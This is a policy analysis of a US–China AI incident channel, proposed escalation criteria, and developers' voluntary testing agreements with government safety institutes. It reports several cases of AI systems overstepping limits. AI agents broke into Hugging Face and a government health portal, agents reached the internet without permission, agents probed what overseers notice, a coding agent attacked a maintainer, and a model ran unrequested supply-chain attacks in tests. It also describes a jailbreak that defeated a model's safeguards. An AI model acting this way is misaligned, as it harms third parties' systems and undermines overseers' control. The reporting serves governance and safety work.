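The governments disagreed openly only about the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry answered that it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested further discussion, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The ministry was politely declining to use the term. Neither text explains what counts as an incident, and that omission matters more than the name.

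The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text describes it as yet to be set up. Yet both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments counted the September talks as the first. The dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The leaders already planned to meet in Shenzhen in November, so this difference in dates probably had no practical effect.

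The Chinese text omits the word "bilateral", but this makes little difference because the sentence already begins with "both sides". Otherwise, the State Council's English follows the American wording so closely that the negotiators probably worked from a shared draft.

More importantly, in both versions the governments agreed to a communication channel instead of the notification mechanism Bessent had proposed. Under a notification mechanism, a government that learns of a qualifying incident is expected to warn the other. The channel gives the governments a means of sending such warnings, but neither version includes a promise to send them.

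The Chinese release also mentions a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists this plan outside the eight outcomes. It is therefore unclear whether a warning about an AI agent disrupting a military network would go through the AI channel or the military one.

### What is public about the channel

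Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November that the channel would let each country alert the other directly to serious incidents, and that the dialogue around it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. This was an expectation rather than an agreement, and the September texts do not mention testing.

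The threshold for using the channel remains unknown. Just after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the governments would tell each other. Bessent has since described the qualifying incidents only loosely, in September as incidents that could affect national security and in November as serious incidents.

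The difference could decide real cases. If an American agent got into a Chinese health portal and did as little damage as the Medicare breach, US officials might reasonably conclude that the intrusion did not threaten national security, but still consider it serious because the agent had entered a foreign government's system without permission.

Neither government appears to have said which office will send and receive messages, who will staff it, what a message must contain, or whether the recipient must reply. Without a reply, the sender cannot tell whether the other side has accepted that an intrusion was accidental or is preparing to retaliate.

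It is also unclear whether a government that received a warning could pass it on to its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in China and technology policy, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that the channel's durability would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The article also includes suggestions for a threshold, but other experts have made more detailed proposals.

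Triolo also thinks that each government first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. A Chinese system of this kind would still have a gap. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all Chinese models are open source, and people can run them without the developer's knowledge. If someone in a third country built an agent on a Chinese model and lost control of it, the Chinese government might learn of the incident no sooner than the American government.

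### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule partly targeted data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

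The US had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about it on the day of the chip rule, China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form closed and exclusive groups (China News Service, 2026).

Chips still affected the relationship even though they had been kept off the agenda. The Treasury led the talks with China, but another department could tighten chip controls the same week the leaders were due to meet. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that the two countries had to manage the dispute to prevent further deterioration. He thought the US should take concrete steps to repair the damage.

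China protested but did not call off the meeting. Mao said the governments were still in contact about it, and three days later Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety. The talks seem to have continued despite the rule, but this was a mild test. There was no sign that the channel was operating yet, so China apparently had no flow of warnings to cut off in response.

### Shenzhen: the written record and Bessent's account

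Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The written record on AI is brief. Global Times, drawing on Xinhua, reports that Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. He had said much the same about human control in September.

Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day on CNBC, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to a VOA report the following week, no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

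The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that Bessent's own wording also varied. He first referred to "any military decisions", which could include a missile-defence system's decision to fire at an incoming missile. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A commander could satisfy that version by approving an attack and then letting AI choose the individual targets.

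Either version would go further than the 2024 understanding in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Until either government publishes the terms, it is safer to treat the military agreement as Bessent's description of a conversation.

The agreement would also do little for the incident channel, because it concerns how armed forces deliberately use AI, whereas the incidents of 2026 mostly began in companies' own tests and research. Bessent, who had proposed warning China about incidents, also said in the same interview that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

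### Whether the channel has opened

As of late November, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open, and there was no public evidence that either had used it, though they could have done so secretly. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of dialogue promised for November in the September texts, or whether both sides counted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as that round. Bessent had said before the meeting that it would advance the dialogue.

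The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of 2026. Both September texts record the leaders' intention to attend each other's summits, but neither commits them to a result on AI there. The Miami summit could still be useful if the governments announced which offices would handle messages and when they would start.

The summit comes only weeks before the trade truce expires on 10 January, so the leaders will have to divide their attention between tariffs and AI. Bessent and He have the authority to start the channel, but because they are also responsible for trade, the talks on AI could stop along with those on trade if the truce collapsed.

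### Whether a thin channel is worth having

Supporters do not claim that the channel will settle much by itself. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the agreement to keep talking is significant and that other countries may copy the notification mechanism, but he expects substance only after the two sides have built some trust. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the September summit as a whole produced no major breakthrough but established working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

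MacCarthy and Schonander would start with regular exchanges between technical specialists, perhaps with a promise to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, if at all. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

If a government found a rival's agents in its network, as Hugging Face found OpenAI's, such a habit could also help it believe that the intrusion was an accident. A single message might not persuade it, because a state that had attacked deliberately could say the same. The agents' logs might prove the intrusion was accidental, but they would also reveal how the agents worked. A record of honest warnings about minor incidents would make a later claim that an intrusion was accidental more credible, which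 is a good reason to begin with cases that neither side finds very embarrassing.

Sceptics doubt that the two rivals can cooperate even this much. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. The administration has since entered such talks, but Trump still describes AI as a race that the US must win.

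Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. He differs from the supporters mainly in how far he expects the talks to go.

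The US could also give too much away. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of China winning concessions by claiming to be behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, which led to agreements that Washington now thinks put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler told the newspaper that the Trump administration needed "clear-eyed expectations" based on American interests. The risk seems less serious for an incident channel, at least while the US can choose what to send and the talks exclude chips.

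Most of the early warnings would probably come from the United States, because the best-documented agent break-ins of 2026 all involved American developers. The US would be telling its main rival about American companies' failures and might receive little in return for some time. Sharing the warnings would be worthwhile to avoid a dangerous misunderstanding, but the published texts don't require American officials to do so.

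## Proposals for which incidents should be notified across borders

The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel but did not specify what they should communicate through it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end".

### What an agreement has to specify

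The threshold for which events call for a warning can depend on the harm done, the type of event, or what nearly happened. The deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. In the Medicare case, a 48-hour limit counted from the break-in would have expired long before OpenAI knew about the break-in, while one counted from discovery would have expired in mid-August at the latest.

The message needs agreed fields so that officials can fill it in quickly and their counterparts can understand its terms. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026) suggests adapting existing templates, such as the OECD's reporting framework. The contact point should be a named office with staff on duty, since OpenAI's warning to Australia sat in a public inbox for about 35 hours. That office also needs some authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic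 Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

Authentication lets the recipient confirm that a message came from the other government, but not that its contents are true. The agreement should also set rules for using a warning, such as whether the recipient may pass it to its own companies or intelligence services, or use it to justify sanctions. Finally, the agreement should cover follow-up, including whether the recipient must reply, when the sender must correct its first account, and whether the two sides review the incident together.

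### Eight criteria for escalation

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a threshold. It reduces 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, arranged as questions in a flowchart. An assessor answers the questions in order and stops when an answer settles whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. Escalation calls for a coordinated international response, an alert passes on information or offers help, and a discarded incident leads to no international action.

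The assessor first checks whether AI was a cause of the incident. If the assessor is confident that it was not, the assessment ends, but a doubtful case stays open while people look for evidence. At Gate 2, the assessor checks whether the system belongs to an excluded field, such as defence, though the framework itself proposes no exclusions.

Gate 3 contains the triggers that apply before anyone has confirmed harm. An incident escalates immediately in any of these cases:

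- An AI system has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system), and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.

Early notification matters because a developer may be able to see its weights being copied but not what the thief later does with them in another country.

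Gate 4 tests for patterns across incidents. Incidents with a common cause count as a group if they happen within 30 days and share technology, such as the same model. The limit is 60 days if they share a setting, such as the way people deploy agents, and 90 days if different models independently behave in the same way.

Gate 5 is a check for whether harm has occurred in any of ten categories, including physical injury, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms. The harm is then rated on a five-level scale, and a rating of Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") in any category leads to escalation.

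Less severe incidents go on to Gate 6, which escalates those with confirmed harm in two or more countries. If harm is still spreading across a border, Gate 6 also escalates the incident when containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible; otherwise it issues an alert. Gate 7 escalates contained incidents whose permanent damage has consequences for other countries. Gate 8 issues an alert for a near miss that would have reached at least Level 4 if the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

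Gate 5 fits poorly with the framework's purpose. It escalates a Level 4 accident even if the accident begins and ends in one country that can handle it alone, which the paper elsewhere calls "a domestic matter".

### What the ten test cases showed

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten documented incidents. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The five escalated cases were:

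- a state-backed espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code
- the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a propaganda campaign by Russian military intelligence
- a related operation to plant disinformation in the data that AI companies use for training.

The alerts concerned an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

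Two of the three discards look like mistakes under the framework's own rules. One was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza, which would have been the most severe incident in the set. The researchers discarded it under a military exclusion, although the framework, according to its text, has no such exclusion. They suggest referring such cases elsewhere instead of discarding them.

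The other was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had established whether the suspect had used AI, so the case failed at Gate 1, even though doubtful cases are supposed to stay open at that gate. Indian investigators and OpenAI held the evidence that could have settled the question.

Excluding the remaining incident is easier to defend. OpenAI allegedly did not alert Canadian police to violent conversations between its model and a user who later carried out a school shooting. An alert might have helped to prevent the attack, but there was no evidence that the model had caused it.

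The severity scale also worked badly for the deepfake and psychological harm cases, because its higher levels depend on tangible outcomes. According to the paper's main text, neither case reached Level 4 in any category, but an appendix gives the psychological harm a 4. Both cases escalated mainly because the harm crossed borders.

OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. Harm of this kind from a chatbot available worldwide always crosses borders, so Gate 6 would require permanent escalation. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose agreeing on a baseline and escalating when the rate or severity rises above it.

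The Russian cases exposed a weakness in the time limits. Intelligence agencies and journalists connected the incidents months or years later, and the framework cannot reopen an expired period.

The researchers chose and scored the ten cases themselves, so the test cannot show how often the framework would be wrong in practice. It is more useful for finding rules that two careful assessors could apply differently.

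### The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, gate by gate

The framework predates both of OpenAI's best-documented break-ins. The table applies it to them using the facts now public.

| Gate | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, though Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were | Yes, but OpenAI found out only later, by 12 August |
| 2. Is it in scope? | Yes | Yes |
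| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | Unclear until OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July | Probably not |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Probably, but most of the related incidents were still secret | Probably, with Hugging Face |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | Probably not, but the extent was unclear at first | Probably not, if the agent saw no patient records |
| 6. Does it need international coordination? | Yes, if it harmed users or services abroad | Not on its own |
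| 7. Does permanent damage affect other countries? | Probably not | Probably not |
| 8. Was it a serious near miss? | Probably | Depends on what the agent could have reached |
| Likely outcome | Alert or escalation | Alert or discard alone; escalation if grouped with Hugging Face |

For the Hugging Face incident, the answer at Gate 3 depends on the date. On 16 July nobody had identified the developer, so nobody could confirm that it could shut the agents down. A strict assessor would have escalated the incident that day. A more lenient assessor could point to the coding agent test case. The operator was unknown there too, but Gomez and colleagues assumed that the developer could still intervene because the agent had stayed within its permitted environment. OpenAI's agents had left theirs, which favours the strict reading.

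At Gate 4, the two break-ins both involved agents using software tools on their own, which the framework gives as an example of a shared setting. They also happened about three weeks apart, within its 60-day limit. If the assessor groups them, the harm spans Australia and the United States, and Gate 6 leads to escalation. But only OpenAI could have connected the two, and it had not yet found the Medicare breach when it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

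Gate 6 on its own gives an odd result for the Medicare breach. It counts the countries where harm occurred, so an American company's agent entering an Australian government system counts as an incident in one country. Yet Australia needed a warning from abroad because a foreign company held the information.

The breach could still produce an alert at Gate 8 if the agent might have reached patient records and caused severe harm. OpenAI could say what its agent had tried to do, but Services Australia was better placed to know what could be reached through the portal, so they would have had to talk to each other to judge this reliably.

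### A standing dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has published two proposals for the United States and China. The broader one, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a permanent forum to develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and let the two sides consult after an incident and review what happened.

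The proposal is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and of some benefit to both governments. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee specialised subgroups, and the governments would introduce the structure in phases.

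The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Including industry matters because companies often hold the facts a review would need, though the possible presence of foreign competitors could make them cautious.

The dialogue could start with an imperfect threshold. After a case like the Medicare breach, the two sides could discuss whether it should have led to a warning and revise the definition. That takes longer than writing down a threshold, but the ten test cases show that testing a definition on real incidents can expose rules that assessors might apply differently.

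### A dedicated channel

Elmgren and Koh focus on emergencies. They published their provisional recommendations after the Beijing summit in May 2026 and argue that existing lines of communication fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience.

The Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. The officials who use the existing lines may lack the expertise to judge what an AI malfunction means, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for discussing one. Political tension can also stop communication. China left American calls unanswered after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

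Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run a voluntary channel and use it regularly between emergencies. One option is for the US State Department to lead, with technical support from CAISI (now CAISSI), and for China's Foreign Ministry and internet regulator to be its counterparts. The State Department already runs a centre for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. So far, Scott Bessent and He Lifeng have led the talks, which ties the channel more closely to trade than this plan would.

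An earlier proposal, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), drew on the US–Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on communicating about nuclear accidents. It called for either a new direct line between the US and China or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing lines. The proposal covered military as well as civilian systems, and could include advance notice of major training runs. Such notice would reveal a company's plans to its foreign competitors, so it would probably be harder to negotiate than warnings about accidents.

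In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. Bessent's description of the new channel, as reported by the news agency Report, would not cover this case because it mentions only incidents involving each country's own models. Elmgren and Koh's version could cover it, because it includes loss of control and unintended effects across borders.

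Ruhl acknowledged that China had ignored hotlines in earlier crises, and saw this as a reason to work harder at making their use a habit. The regular exchanges Elmgren and Koh propose are a practical way to do that, though a government could still refuse to answer during a serious dispute.

Their definition of an incident covers only cases where an AI system endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". The Medicare breach would not qualify, and the attack on Hugging Face probably would not either. The definition also excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests a wider agenda for the dialogue, covering misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks.

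Elmgren and Koh also mention a three-tier framework for using the channel but do not describe the tiers. They would keep disputes over attribution out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. This would prevent the channel from being used for accusations, but the rules would still need to let a sender admit that the agents belonged to its own company, which may be the most useful message after an accidental intrusion.

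### False alarms and missed warnings

A lower threshold for notification catches more of the dangerous incidents but also produces more warnings that turn out not to matter. In an invented example, 1,010 AI incidents with some foreign connection occur in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous enough for another government to need a warning.

| Illustrative result | Narrow threshold | Broad threshold, including near misses |
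|---|---|---|
| Warnings sent | 15 | 209 |
| Dangerous incidents caught | 5 | 9 |
| Dangerous incidents missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 200 |

The broad threshold catches four more dangerous incidents but causes 190 more false alarms. It is therefore worthwhile if missing a dangerous incident does more than 47.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (190 divided by 4). That seems likely if the missed warning could have prevented a military crisis, but less likely if it concerned a minor data breach.

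The calculation assumes that officials read every message equally carefully. Under the broad threshold, only about one message in 23 concerns a dangerous incident. If officials overlooked half of all messages, they would notice 4.5 dangerous incidents on average, fewer than the five they would catch by reading carefully under the narrow threshold.

### The case for a narrow threshold

A narrow threshold is also easier for rivals to agree on. Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments define red lines for matters including AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next phase of talks. A government may also be more willing to admit an accident the other side has already noticed than a near miss the other side would never have discovered.

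Near misses are also difficult to define. Gomez and colleagues report that the OECD put them in a broader category of hazards because experts could not reliably tell them apart from other events that caused no harm. Their Gate 8 requires an assessor to estimate how bad an averted accident would have been, so a government that would rather stay silent can judge that the harm would have been minor.

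### The case for including near misses

The main argument for including near misses is that the early signs of a dangerous failure may cause no harm. An agent might repeatedly test what it can access and which actions its overseers notice. Gomez and colleagues think this behaviour could be the most important early warning of a loss of control, yet incident databases usually leave it out. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May, well before they broke into Hugging Face.

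Officials could address the worry about too many messages by sharing near misses in a periodic summary and reserving the urgent line for events that need a quick response. Both IAPS proposals include routine exchanges that would suit such a summary.

The urgent threshold would be harder to evade if it relied on facts the developer could observe. Gomez and colleagues recommend this approach where nobody can yet measure harm reliably. For example, the agreement could require a warning whenever an AI agent enters a computer system in the other country without permission. An equivalent rule with Australia would have covered the Medicare breach as soon as OpenAI discovered it, without anyone estimating its severity. The rule might produce many minor warnings if agents often entered foreign systems by accident, so the governments would need to review it after a trial period.

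Even a clear rule depends on companies telling their governments about incidents, and Triolo wants domestic reporting duties in place first. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting in both countries is underdeveloped, but would start building the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long. Until those systems exist, a government could warn the other country only about incidents that its companies chose to report or its own agencies happened to find.

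## Developers' agreements with government testers

A government can test a model itself instead of waiting for an incident report, if the developer provides the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI (now CAISSI) obtain models through voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements came under strain in 2026, when the US government twice acted to limit which foreigners could use or test American models.

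### What the agreements contain

The first American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

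On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the parties to the earlier agreements had renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not list the terms that changed. The agreements' stated purposes now include a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The announcement does not mention Britain, although the 2024 one promised close collaboration with the British institute.

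Less is public about UK AISI's agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes them as voluntary arrangements under which major developers provide models before deployment.

Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a penalty for withholding a model or a notice period for leaving an agreement. In practice, a developer that has signed an agreement still seems to decide for each new model whether to hand it over.

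### From access to publication

Government testers usually want to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. To help CAISI measure capabilities, developers often give it a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of the US government can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards by trying to defeat them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

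The testers then tell the developer privately what they found, so that it can fix problems before the release. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described such work with the two institutes. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers had provided "deep system access", which is more than ordinary customers get.

Before an evaluation is published, someone has to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. NIST has not explained in its announcements who does this, or whether a developer can object to findings as well as to sensitive details. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the developer influenced a published evaluation.

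Many results are never made public, and even the list of models under test can be confidential. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, but NIST did not name the models. In January a member of the UK Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

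UK AISI publishes some evaluations of named models and also reports on general trends. For example, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of the institute's first trends report, mentions that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Such findings can inform policy in any country, but they do not identify for foreign governments which models are a concern.

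### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a British minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was among the few bodies that had the model before its release.

The institute published its findings on Mythos on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. It called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models", according to MLex (2026). Mythos succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

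Three successes in ten attempts is enough to worry a defender, since an attacker can keep trying. But the network was simulated, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do against a real network whose owners were watching for intruders.

Publication gave governments without access to the model an independent estimate of its abilities, but they still could not use the model to search their own systems. Some Indian government agencies had gained access by the end of June, according to unnamed sources in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

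Few refusals are publicly documented. The known Chinese request came from a think tank, not the government. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months before it began testing the successor model, Mythos 5, in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of the governments that asked.

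### The June export order

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the US Commerce Department, an order that tells a particular company it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that citizens of allied countries were not exempt.

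Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found they could do the same. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) instead attributes the order to a hacking incident linked to China. Anthropic's timeline mentions no such incident.

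It is unclear whether foreign institutes lost access. The wording of the order covered them, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it shut out cyber defenders from partner countries. Anthropic's statements describe a suspension for all users, with no exception for government testers. UK AISI therefore probably lost access to the live models, but neither Anthropic's statements nor the minister's remarks to the Lords on 16 June confirm this. Even if access was interrupted, the institute's work on Mythos 5 did not end. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that UK AISI could test the model even though the US government's review had limited it to selected American organisations.

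The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing a date for restoring Mythos 5 to Glasswing's foreign partners.

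By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the US government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It made no similar promises to foreign governments.

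Anthropic presented these promises as voluntary, but it published them on the day the government lifted an order that had taken its best models off the market. A company in that position is less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies. In its first statement, Anthropic had instead asked for a transparent process, set out in law, for blocking unsafe releases.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

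Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations received the model. UK AISI later wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

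Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the White House had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. The suspicion looked more plausible by 25 September, when news outlets reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given as "because they're American companies". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed this.

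The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

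Narayan was asked whether the arrangement would last. He said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. No later change appears to have become public by early December.

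Analysts disagreed about what the loss of Mythos 5.1 meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expected more refusals because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the decision set a worrying precedent for safety because he considers UK AISI to have more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the US also loses out when its government excludes British testers, because fewer skilled people examine the models that Americans use.

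### The Astra results

OpenAI gave UK AISI its GPT-6 Astra model before releasing it in early September. On 28 September, within days of the reports about the White House's request, the institute published unfavourable results. In simulated tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they rely on. It did so without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

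A foreign government had thus published an embarrassing finding about a leading American model, using access that the developer had provided voluntarily. The White House restored the institute's access to American models two weeks later, so the report evidently did not end that access. But this is only one case, and the public learned of the results after OpenAI had begun selling Astra. A developer might react differently if results came out before a release and threatened to delay it.

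### Embedded evaluators

A government institute that receives a nearly finished model would not see incidents that begin in a developer's own tests, but an outside evaluator working inside the company might. On 9 September, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

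Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). As of early December, neither company appears to have announced that an evaluator has started work under these pledges.

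The value of these agreements will depend on details that are still missing. An evaluator who can read a company's internal logs but needs its permission to discuss them would help the company more than any government. In a case like the Medicare breach, it would be useful for the evaluator to be able to warn the victim, or at least a government institute, when the company delays doing so.

### Depth and choice

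The best argument for voluntary access is that it can reveal more than a law could. A statute could require a developer to hand over a model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, but it could less easily make engineers share what they already suspect is wrong with the model. The institutes have had models without safeguards, deep system access and help from developers' staff. UK AISI had Mythos Preview in April, when ENISA was still months from testing any Mythos model.

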